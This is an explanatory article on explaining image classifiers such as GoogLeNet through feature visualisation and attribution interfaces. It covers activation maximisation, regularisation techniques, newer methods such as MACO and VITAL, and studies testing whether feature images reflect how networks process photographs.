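# Explaining neural network decisions with feature visualisation and attribution interfaces

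## The network, its activations and the 2018 article

Feature visualisation and attribution are two ways of explaining a neural network, a program that computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers learned from training examples. Feature visualisation produces images that show what a part of the network responds to. Attribution estimates how much a part of the input, or of the network, contributed to an output. An explanation interface combines both in a display that a person can explore. The main example is a set of displays that Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) built for the image classifier GoogLeNet in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They wanted such explanations partly out of scientific curiosity and partly to detect bias in models and gain confidence about how a network will behave in the real world.

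### How GoogLeNet turns a photograph into class scores

GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, won the classification contest of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) trained it on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Some of the labels are similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks over many crops of each photograph. Its top five guesses left out the correct label 6.67% of the time, compared with 10.07% for a single network with a single crop.

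GoogLeNet receives a photograph, for example of a Labrador retriever, as 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Its first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, 7 by 7 pixels across in this layer. The network multiplies the pixel values in one patch of the photograph by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats this. The sliding operation is called a convolution, which gives convolutional networks their name. Each filter produces a grid of 112 by 112 numbers, each measuring how well one patch matches the filter's pattern. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a diagonal edge will respond to it anywhere in the picture.

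The next layer applies its filters in the same way, but to the 64 grids from the first layer instead of the three colours, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights, most of them in nine modules that the interpretability literature names mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. Each module runs filters of three sizes side by side, together with a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and joins the results. Further pooling steps between some modules halve the height and width of the grid. By mixed5b the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7, and the number of detectors has grown from 64 to 1,024.

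The network learns these detectors without an engineer designing them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network labels the training photographs well, and the filters come to detect whatever patterns help with that task. Most of what needs explaining happens in the hidden layers, which are the layers between the pixels and the class scores.

At the top, the network averages each of the 1,024 grids down to a single number. For each class it then computes a weighted sum of those 1,024 averages. The result is the logit of the class, its raw score. A last function, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

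P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σₖ exp(S(k))

Here S(c) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. The difference between logit and probability matters for explanations because a probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. Suppose Labrador retriever and beagle were the only classes and both had a logit of 5. Each would have a probability of 0.5. If the beagle's logit fell to 3, the Labrador's probability would rise to 0.88, even though its own logit had not changed.

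### The activation cube and its slices

For one photograph, a hidden layer outputs a three-dimensional block of numbers called activations. Two of the dimensions correspond to positions in the image, and the third corresponds to the detectors. A higher activation means a stronger response. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats this block as a cube, and most of the later vocabulary refers to ways of cutting it.

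The layer mixed4d, used in several of the article's examples, has a grid of 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, according to the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. A single photograph therefore produces 103,488 activations in this layer (the 2018 article refers more loosely to tens of thousands of neurons). If A is the cube, x and y give the position and z gives the channel, the slices are as follows.

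| Slice | Notation | Meaning | In mixed4d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A[x, y, z] | One detector at one position | 103,488 neurons, one activation each |
| Channel | A[:, :, z] | One detector at every position | 528 channels, 196 activations each |
| Spatial position | A[x, y, :] | All detectors at one position | 196 positions, 528 activations each |

Each channel's 14 by 14 activations form a coarse map of where in the photograph one detector responded. The activations at a single spatial position combine everything that the layer detected there.

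A direction is a weighted combination of channels, with one weight v(z) for each of the 528 channels in mixed4d. Its activation at a position is the sum of v(z) · A[x, y, z] over all channels. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions matter because training does not force the network to keep one idea in one channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that random directions in GoogLeNet often seem interpretable too, though less often than single channels. They also said they had almost no idea how to pick out meaningful directions. A "unit" is the neuron, channel or direction that an explanation is about.

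### Two questions about a floppy ear

The same three researchers split the study of such networks into two lines of work. Feature visualisation uses examples to show what a unit responds to. Attribution is the study of what contributed to the network's output for a particular input. The terms were still unsettled in 2017, and some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

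The photograph in the 2018 article shows a Labrador puppy beside a kitten, and GoogLeNet detects a floppy ear in it, among other things. A reader cannot tell this from the raw activations. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in the Google blog post that announced the article under the same title, gave "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of a reading that means little even to experts. Attribution alone might establish that this neuron raised the Labrador logit considerably, but the reader would still not know what the neuron detects. A heatmap over the photograph is somewhat more informative because it can mark the area around the ear as important. But that area also contains fur, a colour and an outline against the background, and the heatmap does not show which of these the network used. An image of what the neuron responds to resembles a drooping ear, so the reader can identify neuron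 538 as a floppy-ear detector.

Feature visualisation alone describes a unit in general, so the image is the same for every photograph. It does not show whether the unit was active for this puppy, or whether later layers used that activity. A detector can also support several classes. According to Olah and Satyanarayan, detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of both "Labrador retriever" and "beagle". The detector may therefore largely explain why the network favoured a dog over the tiger cat in the same picture, but hardly explain why it favoured a Labrador over a beagle. To find out, one has to compute the unit's contribution to each class separately.

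"Floppy ear" is a rough human label for the detector. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ear is and in what surrounds it, so the 2018 displays show the feature image itself instead of a word. Some patterns that a network learns have no handy name. The article's example is the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water.

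### Origins, 2009 to 2017

Both methods grew from the gradient, which measures how much a unit's activation changes for a small change in each pixel. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) started from random pixels and followed the gradient until a hidden unit responded strongly, which they called activation maximisation. They used deep belief networks and autoencoders, which learn without labels, rather than convolutional classifiers, and trained them on handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of the nine random starting points they tried led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. This suggested that one picture might characterise a unit, but the networks were small and the images simple.

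Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a convolutional network with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They generated an image for a class by raising its logit rather than its probability, because, as in the beagle example, the probability can also be raised by lowering the other classes' logits. The same paper introduced a saliency map, which uses the gradient of the class score for a given photograph to mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. The paper thus presented feature visualisation and attribution as separate images, and only the saliency map was tied to a particular photograph.

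In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google used related techniques to exaggerate whatever a layer detected in a picture, turning clouds into birds and dogs. The code became public as DeepDream and attracted many artists. When the researchers generated images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached, which suggests that the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without a weightlifter. Such an image shows that the network associates arms with dumbbells, but not that an arm changed its decision on any particular photograph.

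Earlier images had shown what whole classes and layers respond to. *Feature Visualization* did this for single units and included images for every channel of GoogLeNet. The images show detectors progressing from edges in the early layers to parts of animals and buildings in the later ones. In the blog post of the following year, Olah and Satyanarayan pointed out that this work had not connected these neurons to what the network does in practice.

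### The 2018 article

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* appeared in Distill, an online journal with interactive figures, on 6 March 2018. Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev wrote it. Olah was a research scientist and Satyanarayan a visiting researcher at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Mordvintsev had made the first demonstrations in 2015, using feature images, activations and a method for compressing many numbers into few. Olah generalised them in 2017 and added attribution, and Satyanarayan created most of the final displays.

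Their main claim is that feature visualisation, attribution and data compression can be combined. Machine-learning researchers, they wrote, had developed these methods separately and had paid little attention to how a person would use the results, while researchers in human-computer interaction had designed rich displays for neural networks but had not engaged deeply with the methods. The article offers a scheme for listing the possible combinations, in which a designer chooses which layers to show, how to divide their activation cubes, and whether to display activations or attributions. Each method can be replaced by another of its kind. For attribution, they used a simple linear approximation, remarked that no method was clearly the right one, and expected that a better one could take its place.

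The 2018 article criticises saliency maps, then the usual way to present attribution, partly because they rely on pixels. A single pixel has little meaning apart from its neighbours, its value shifts with brightness and contrast, and it is far removed from an idea such as "Labrador retriever". A traditional map also covers only one class at a time, doesn't let users examine a point more closely and leaves out the hidden layers. Saliency maps can still carry real information about where the evidence lies. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with an error of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error of 29.9% but, unlike theirs, had been trained on the locations of objects. Their own entry from the year before had also been trained on locations and still did worse, at 50.0%. The 2018 article keeps heatmaps in its displays but moves the attribution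 to the hidden layers, where users can ask whether the floppy ear detected at a position mattered instead of whether the colour of a pixel did.

The evidence in the article consists of worked examples, mostly on GoogLeNet. The authors chose this network because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. Success on GoogLeNet is therefore weak evidence about how readable other models would be, although the authors released code for trying the method on them. They called their interfaces speculative and reported no experiment with users. Only testing with users can show whether the interfaces meet the authors' standard for trustworthiness, which is that an interface should not lead the people who explore it to wrong conclusions about the model.

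The authors questioned whether attribution can be trusted, since an output may depend on interactions between inputs that no division into separate contributions captures. They also questioned whether a neuron keeps the same meaning from one photograph to the next. Many neurons in GoogLeNet seemed to, but the authors also found polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One is unit 55 in layer mixed4e, for which *Feature Visualization* shows cats, foxes and car bodies. If a display represents this unit with a picture of a cat, that picture can appear when the network is given a photograph of a car. The 2018 authors suggested that an interface could show several different images for such a unit, or replace the channels with directions that separate the meanings.

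## How to make an image that shows what a unit responds to

The feature images in the 2018 displays come from activation maximisation, a method that Erhan and colleagues tried on small networks in 2009. It changes the picture and keeps the network's weights fixed. The basic procedure is short, and most later research has gone into making the resulting picture readable. Each technique used for this also affects what the picture can show.

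### Choosing an objective and following the gradient

The procedure maximises a number called the objective. For a neuron, the objective is the single activation A[x, y, z], and the pattern appears at one place in the image. For a channel, it is the average of A[:, :, z] over all positions. Each additional copy of the pattern raises this average, so the image tends to fill with copies. *Feature Visualization* used a channel objective for most of its images. For an output class, the usual objective is the logit.

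For a direction, the objective is the weighted sum that defines its activation. The same objective can produce an image of everything a layer detected at one position in a photograph. In mixed4d, for example, the weights v(z) are the 528 activations at that position. The result is a single image of the combination, which is easier to read than 528 images of separate channels.

The search starts from random noise. From here on, x stands for the entire image and a(x) for the objective. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels, which then move a small step in the direction that increases the objective:

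xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 such steps each. Most versions of the method add a second term that keeps the picture within bounds, so that the full problem becomes:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The "argmax" is the image x* that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for properties that natural images rarely have, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. λ sets the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 only the activation counts, while a very large λ produces a smooth picture that has little to do with the unit.

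A high logit does not guarantee that the picture shows what is distinctive about a class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. Maximising its logit tends to raise the logit of the similar-looking impala too, sometimes above the hartebeest's own. Maximising the probability would discourage this, but its gradient is awkward:

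∂P(c)/∂x = P(c) · [∂S(c)/∂x − Σₖ P(k) · ∂S(k)/∂x]

If the starting noise gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability P(c) of about 0.001, that factor makes each step about a thousand times smaller. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of the probability, which has the same gradient without the factor P(c). *Feature Visualization* reports no benefit from an equivalent trick, but notes that probabilities can work well when a second network keeps the images realistic. Nguyen and colleagues used such a network, which may explain the difference.

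### Why the plain method produces noise

Without a regulariser, the search usually ends in a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns. Nguyen and colleagues show one for the "bell pepper" class of CaffeNet, an older image classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, though it looks like coloured static to a person. Such pictures are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. If the search runs long enough, some of the pattern the unit detects in photographs usually appears too, but the noise dominates it.

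*Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions. The filters in GoogLeNet's first layer are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so three or four placements cover each pixel along one axis, depending on whether its position is odd or even. In two dimensions, the count is 9, 12 or 16. The gradient adds up the contributions of all placements, so it is systematically larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern. Pooling has a similar effect. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim to understand the noise completely, and the remedies below adjust the image or the search rather than the cause.

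### Penalties, small movements and Fourier space

The simplest remedy is to penalise high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. R(x) can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another option is to blur the picture slightly at every step, which penalises higher frequencies more strongly. Both approaches remove real edges along with the noise, a serious problem for a unit that detects edges, fur or fine texture. A bilateral filter reduces the damage because it smooths areas but preserves strong edges.

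Another remedy is to move the picture slightly before each step. Noise patterns often depend on the exact alignment of pixels with filters, so a shift of a few pixels destroys their effect, whereas a drawing of an ear still looks like an ear. The objective becomes the average activation over many random transformations. *Feature Visualization* shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The unit responds less strongly to the resulting image, because this method excludes patterns that excite the unit strongly in only one alignment.

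The third remedy is to adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave it contains. In natural images, neighbouring pixels are similar and most of the energy lies in the low frequencies. *Feature Visualization* therefore scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, which lets a single step change a large shape as readily as a fine detail. The red, green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together, so the search uses a colour space that removes these correlations, as measured in the training images.

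This change of coordinates, called preconditioning, keeps the same objective but alters the path of the search, and therefore which of many good solutions it reaches. The images looked much better and developed faster, and preconditioning seemed to reduce the noise even without any other remedy. The researchers could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden regulariser.

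These methods improve details more than overall structure. A CaffeNet image for "bell pepper" may contain several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame instead of one whole fruit. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the network may have learned only the shiny green skin, but the scattered pieces might also be a side effect of the search, which can raise the activation by adding more skin. The image alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

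### Learned image priors

A stronger approach restricts the search to pictures that a second network can paint. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. The search adjusts the code, and the problem becomes:

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

Images made with a generator have natural colours and coherent objects, but a convincing detail may come from the generator instead of the network under study. A generator trained on photographs of dogs might complete a dog's face even if the unit responds only to the ear.

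There is some evidence that the generator does not always hide what the network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, as a programming error might produce, and the generated images had the same wrong colours. They also generated images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they removed the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. In both cases the generator could easily have hidden the network's behaviour by producing more realistic images. Neither case shows how often a generator adds misleading details elsewhere, which the survey names as an open problem.

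### Several images for one unit

A single image can be correct and still mislead readers about what a unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, unit 143 in layer mixed4a appears to respond to the texture of fur, which is common to several images of the unit. One image also shows eyes and downward curves, so a reader who saw only that one might think the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Further images contain no eyes, and one has upward curves. The dataset examples also support the fur explanation, and they include a spoon whose surface looks like dog fur.

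Starting again from different noise rarely produces such variety, as Erhan and colleagues had already found. *Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and rewards them for being different. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G(i, j) = Σ A[x, y, i] · A[x, y, j], summed over all positions

An entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places. The matrix therefore describes the textures in an image without recording where they are. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity of the matrices, summed over all pairs of images:

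C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), for every pair of different images a and b

Cosine similarity is 1 when two matrices have the same proportions and falls as their proportions diverge. The search maximises C together with the activations. For unit 9 in mixed5a, this search produced images of several kinds of balls, whereas the ordinary search had produced one image.

The term can also force differences that don't affect the unit's response. Unrelated details such as eyes may appear, and a set of balls may mix features of footballs and golf balls instead of separating them. One alternative groups the training photographs that excite a unit and starts a search from the average of each group. Another activates a second unit at the same time, so that "piano" and "candle" together yield a candle on a piano. Nguyen and colleagues say that all such methods add settings with no obvious correct value, including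 how different two images should be.

### Dataset examples

Natural images that excite a unit are realistic and need no optimisation, and they can show moderate responses as well as extreme ones. They are the sensible first choice for anyone who has the training data or a similar collection. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges earlier research in which natural images helped people more than synthetic ones did.

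The main weakness of dataset examples is that objects often appear together in photographs. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch matters. People often show only the nine strongest examples, which may miss part of what the unit detects, and the dataset may not contain the informative case. Optimisation can help with these problems because it builds an image from whatever raises the unit's activation. It is also more practical for questions about combinations, such as what an image would need to activate a second unit.

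### MACO and VITAL for newer networks

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet but poorly on later, deeper networks. Fel and colleagues produced images for the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. These images had, on average, far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not fix it.

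Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in the Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. People recognise objects mainly by the phase. MACO fixes all magnitudes at their average over a set of natural images and lets the search adjust only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))]

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. τ is a random transformation, and E averages over these transformations. The search cannot add excess high-frequency energy, so MACO needs no penalty R(x) and no λ. It uses only two transformations, a random crop and added noise, and takes 256 steps. It also averages the gradients from all steps into a transparency map, which fades the parts of the image that hardly affected the unit.

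In tests on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the images that excited the class unit most were the least natural. Removing the crops and the noise from a version of MACO that already lacked the transparency map raised the average logit from 5.05 to 11.7, but it also raised FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, from 208 to 325. Fel and colleagues also warn that an image may have to depart from a natural spectrum to reveal some of the features a network relies on.

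*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in each channel are distributed like those of reference images, instead of maximising an activation. It uses about 50 reference images, either photographs of a class or patches that strongly excite a hidden unit, and compares activations in several layers. Suppose a channel has the values 9, 7, 1 and 8 at four positions in the generated image, and the average reference values in ascending order are 0, 0, 1 and 6. Matching the values by rank gives the targets 6, 0, 0 and 1. The mean squared difference is 27, and the search lowers it by removing most of the strong responses. Repeated copies of a motif therefore disappear unless the reference images also contain them.

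Matching alone would also copy the background. Grass often appears in photographs of birds, so it could appear in the image made for a beak detector. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit. The image then depends on an attribution method as well as on the choice of photographs. When the researchers applied the same weighting to the mushroom class "agaric", only the cap and the colour of the spore print remained. The result may be closer to what the network uses, but it is harder for a person to recognise as a mushroom.

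ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29% for MACO and 21% for the 2017 Fourier method. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, recognised 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. The comparison somewhat favours VITAL because VITAL builds its images to resemble photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues had also reported much better results for MACO on a related network, with six other classifiers recognising between 82% and 97% of its images. Görgün and colleagues found that MACO's accuracy fell from 29% to 2% at a higher image resolution, so MACO's settings may explain much of the disagreement.

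The results for hidden units are more modest. For 90 units, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated each unit most. A VITAL image produced a stronger activation than one of these photographs in about 56% of comparisons, and a MACO image did so in 26%. VITAL also has trouble with complex scenes such as ambulances. Its worse failures were scorpions and water snakes in one vision transformer, where the subject was not clearly visible.

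MACO is more suitable when the image should depend as little as possible on example photographs. VITAL suits large networks when a recognisable image matters more and good reference images are available, but it is less suited to discovering something those images do not contain. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds to make a class image. VITAL takes about 40 seconds for a class image and two to three minutes for a hidden unit.

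### Sampling images instead of maximising

All these searches return one picture or a small set. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should instead describe how a unit changes the whole distribution of natural images. They propose to draw samples from:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0, the samples are ordinary images. At β = 0.5, an image with an activation of 8 is about 20 times as likely as an equally common image with an activation of 2, because exp(0.5 × 6) is about 20. Raising β strengthens the response but moves the samples away from natural images.

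The formula gives the distribution q that is closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level. The most probable image under q maximises s(x) + (1/β) · log p(x), which is activation maximisation with the regulariser R(x) = −log p(x) and λ = 1/β. Total variation and similar penalties are therefore rough guesses about which images are natural.

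The most probable image can still be unrepresentative. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, where the centre is the most probable point but samples almost never lie near it. In 1,000 dimensions, samples lie about 32 standard deviations from the centre, and the chance of finding one within half that distance is below 1 in 10⁶⁰. Real images are more complicated, but the example shows how a maximised image could be the best solution and still look unlike anything that normally excites the unit.

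Dataset examples have a different problem, according to Zhou and colleagues. Choosing all images above an activation threshold is a hard constraint, which excludes even images just below the threshold. Their formula uses a soft constraint that only requires a certain average activation. They compared the two in a two-dimensional toy model, where they could calculate everything, and set both to the same average activation. The table gives distances between distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

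| Average activation | Constraint | Distance from the original distribution | Shift when the target rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hard | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Soft | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| 6 | Hard | 0.418 | 0.032 |
| 6 | Soft | 0.314 | 0.015 |
| 7 | Hard | 0.620 | 0.035 |
| 7 | Soft | 0.510 | 0.019 |

The soft constraint stayed closer to the original distribution at every level and changed less when the target moved. Much of this closeness is by design, because the formula minimises a closely related distance. The soft constraint does not remove the trade-off, since its distance from the original distribution more than tripled as the average activation rose from 5 to 7.

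Nobody knows p(x) for real images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing the noise in many steps. At each step, their sampler predicts the finished picture, passes it through the network under study and nudges the sample to raise the unit's activation. The method only approximates sampling from q, because exact sampling would require a correction that is too hard to compute. Nguyen and colleagues had described a similar method in 2019, which separately pushes the image towards higher activation and towards realism, and adds a little noise for variety.

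Zhou and colleagues tested the sampler on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, which were directions that a separately trained model had extracted from one layer. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people then rated how clearly a set of four images conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The sampler scored 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. This was a small pilot study, and images can convey a clear idea that isn't what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues concede that the diffusion model may favour plausible scenes and leave out unnatural patterns to which the unit also responds. The method is also slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation. It is most useful when a realistic and varied set of images is worth the extra computation, and when dataset examples or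 MACO can serve as a check.

### Software

Google released Lucid, the library behind the 2017 images, with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018, along with notebooks that reproduce the article's images in a browser. Lucid is written for TensorFlow 1, the first generation of Google's machine-learning framework, so it is awkward to use with current models. Xplique, a later library that builds on Lucid, includes the Fourier method and an older method that adjusts pixels directly. Fel and colleagues used both in their comparison. Görgün and colleagues published the code for VITAL, which works with models in PyTorch, now the more common framework in research.

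### Symptoms of a bad run

An unreadable picture can result from poor settings or from the network itself. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that simple activation maximisation gave little insight into classifiers of medical images, and that the pictures could become harder to interpret as the classifiers became more accurate. He also found that a canvas far larger than the network's normal input produces compositions of several elements. Trying the same settings on a unit with a well-known response helps to distinguish between the two causes.

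| Visible symptom | Usual cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Static or a checkerboard | Too little regularisation, or no random shifts | Fourier space and stronger transformations; MACO for deep networks |
| Soft shapes without edges | Too strong a frequency penalty or blur | A lower λ or a bilateral filter |
| The same motif all over the picture | A channel average or an oversized canvas; sometimes a real texture detector | A single-neuron objective and the normal input size |
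| Features of a similar class | A logit that rises together with its neighbours | The logarithm of the probability |
| Strange colours throughout | Correlated colour channels, or channels in the wrong order | Colour decorrelation, then a check of the input code |
| Eyes or other odd details in only some images of a set | Too strong a diversity term | A lower weight, and a comparison with dataset examples |
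| Grass or other scenery around the object | Background that often accompanies the object | Relevance weighting, or photographs without the background |
| A realistic picture with a weak activation | An image prior that outweighs the unit | A higher β or a weaker prior |
| Leftover noise in parts of the frame | Areas that hardly affect the objective | A transparency map |

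## How to check that the image reflects the unit's normal behaviour

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses displays that replace a unit's number with its feature image. As the paper notes, these displays depend on the unit keeping a fairly consistent meaning from one photograph to the next, and on the image showing that meaning.

The researchers' evidence came from their earlier study of GoogLeNet. They had made the images without a learned prior, so everything in them was there because it raised the neuron's activation. They had also inspected photographs from the whole range of activations and used diversity terms to look for other kinds of image that excite the same neuron. However, the article doesn't report how many neurons had a consistent meaning, and the researchers judged by eye whether an image matched the photographs. An ear in a feature image may well have raised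 the activation, but ears in photographs may not raise it in the same way.

### Units with more than one meaning

The image for a polysemantic unit can mislead even when the search works perfectly. Unit 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Suppose the best possible cat picture gave it an activation of 10 and the best car picture gave it 8. A search that found the highest activation would show only a cat. In practice the search can stop at a lower peak, so it might instead show a car, or a mixture of the two that no photograph contains.

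If a unit responds to both cats and cars but its image shows only a cat, the image can make a correct attribution misleading. When the unit raises the logit of "sports car" for a photograph of a car, the attribution score may be accurate, but the cat image beside it suggests that the network took a cat as evidence for a car. Showing several images helps only if the search that generates them finds everything the unit responds to and shows each thing separately. Photographs sorted by activation are more dependable here, provided that the reader looks beyond the strongest few, which might all show cats.

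"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) argues that a detector can be useful without being flawless, and that it can be interesting to find out when one misfires. But a feature image alone isn't enough to distinguish a misfire from a second meaning. If a cat detector responds to one oddly lit car, that is probably an error. If it responds to cars regularly, and later layers use that response to recognise cars, then "cat detector" is the wrong name for it. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to reconstruct a layer's activations using a few directions at a time from a large learned set. These directions may separate such meanings, but their images need checking too.

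### Comparing the image with photographs, layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. They reasoned that a good feature image for a class should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of that class do. For example, cat photographs share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate some of the same detectors, and a good feature image for cats should activate those detectors too.

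They tested this on GoogLeNet's output units because the correct meaning of such a unit is known: it stands for one class. They picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random, made 10 feature images for each with the 2017 Fourier method, and recorded the activations in each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers. For every layer they then measured three similarities:

- between photographs of the same class, which is the most that a good feature image could be expected to reach;
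- between photographs of different classes, which is the level for unrelated pictures;
- between the feature images of a class and photographs of that class.

The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. It is 1 if two images rank all units identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Here is an invented layer with five units:

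| Unit | Cat photograph 1 | Cat photograph 2 | Feature image for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 25 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The two photographs differ only in the order of A and B, and their correlation is 0.9. The correlation between the first photograph and the feature image is 0.3. The feature image's large activations do not lower this value, since only the ranking counts. To make layers comparable, Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the result:

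score = (s_image − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

The three values of s are the average similarities for the feature images, for photographs of different classes and for photographs of the same class. If photographs of cats and aeroplanes had a correlation of 0.2, the score in the example would be (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.14. A score of 1 means the feature image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

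The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a feature image may differ from photographs in edges and colours, but the low scores extended into middle layers that respond to parts of objects. The later rise is weaker evidence of normal behaviour than it appears, because the search raises a class's logit, which GoogLeNet computes directly from the last hidden layer. Some agreement in that layer is to be expected even if the earlier layers processed the image differently.

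Feature images look unlike photographs, and any unusual picture might score badly. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the two comparisons between photographs using two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models' accuracy is roughly 10 to 15% lower on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled one another much more than feature images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, although feature images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

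### How far the result reaches

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but their experiment covers only ten output units, one network and one way of making the images, with 512 steps by default instead of the 2,560 in *Feature Visualization*. It did not test hidden channels, such as those in mixed4d, which are the most relevant case because most images in the 2018 displays belong to them. Geirhos and colleagues reasonably chose output units because nobody knows the correct meaning of a hidden channel in advance.

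The measure also gives every activation in a layer equal weight, including those that later layers hardly use for the class. It compares activations position by position, so a cat's face in an unusual corner counts as a difference. Photographs also vary in layout, which lowers the same-class similarity, but a feature image filled with copies of a motif may differ more. A low score is good evidence that the image excites an unusual overall pattern of units, but the few units that matter most for the class could still be the same ones that photographs excite.

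Even an image that passes the test can mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which all cows stand on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass while its feature image shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The image would pass because it excites the same units as the photographs, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports the same low similarity for conventional feature images and describes a method that avoids it. The search starts from a photograph instead of noise, and a penalty keeps the activations in one hidden layer close to the photograph's. On average over the layers, the resulting images resembled photographs of the class more closely than the photographs resembled one another. This is partly by design, because the penalty acts on hidden activations. Without the penalty, the similarity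 fell towards that of conventional feature images.

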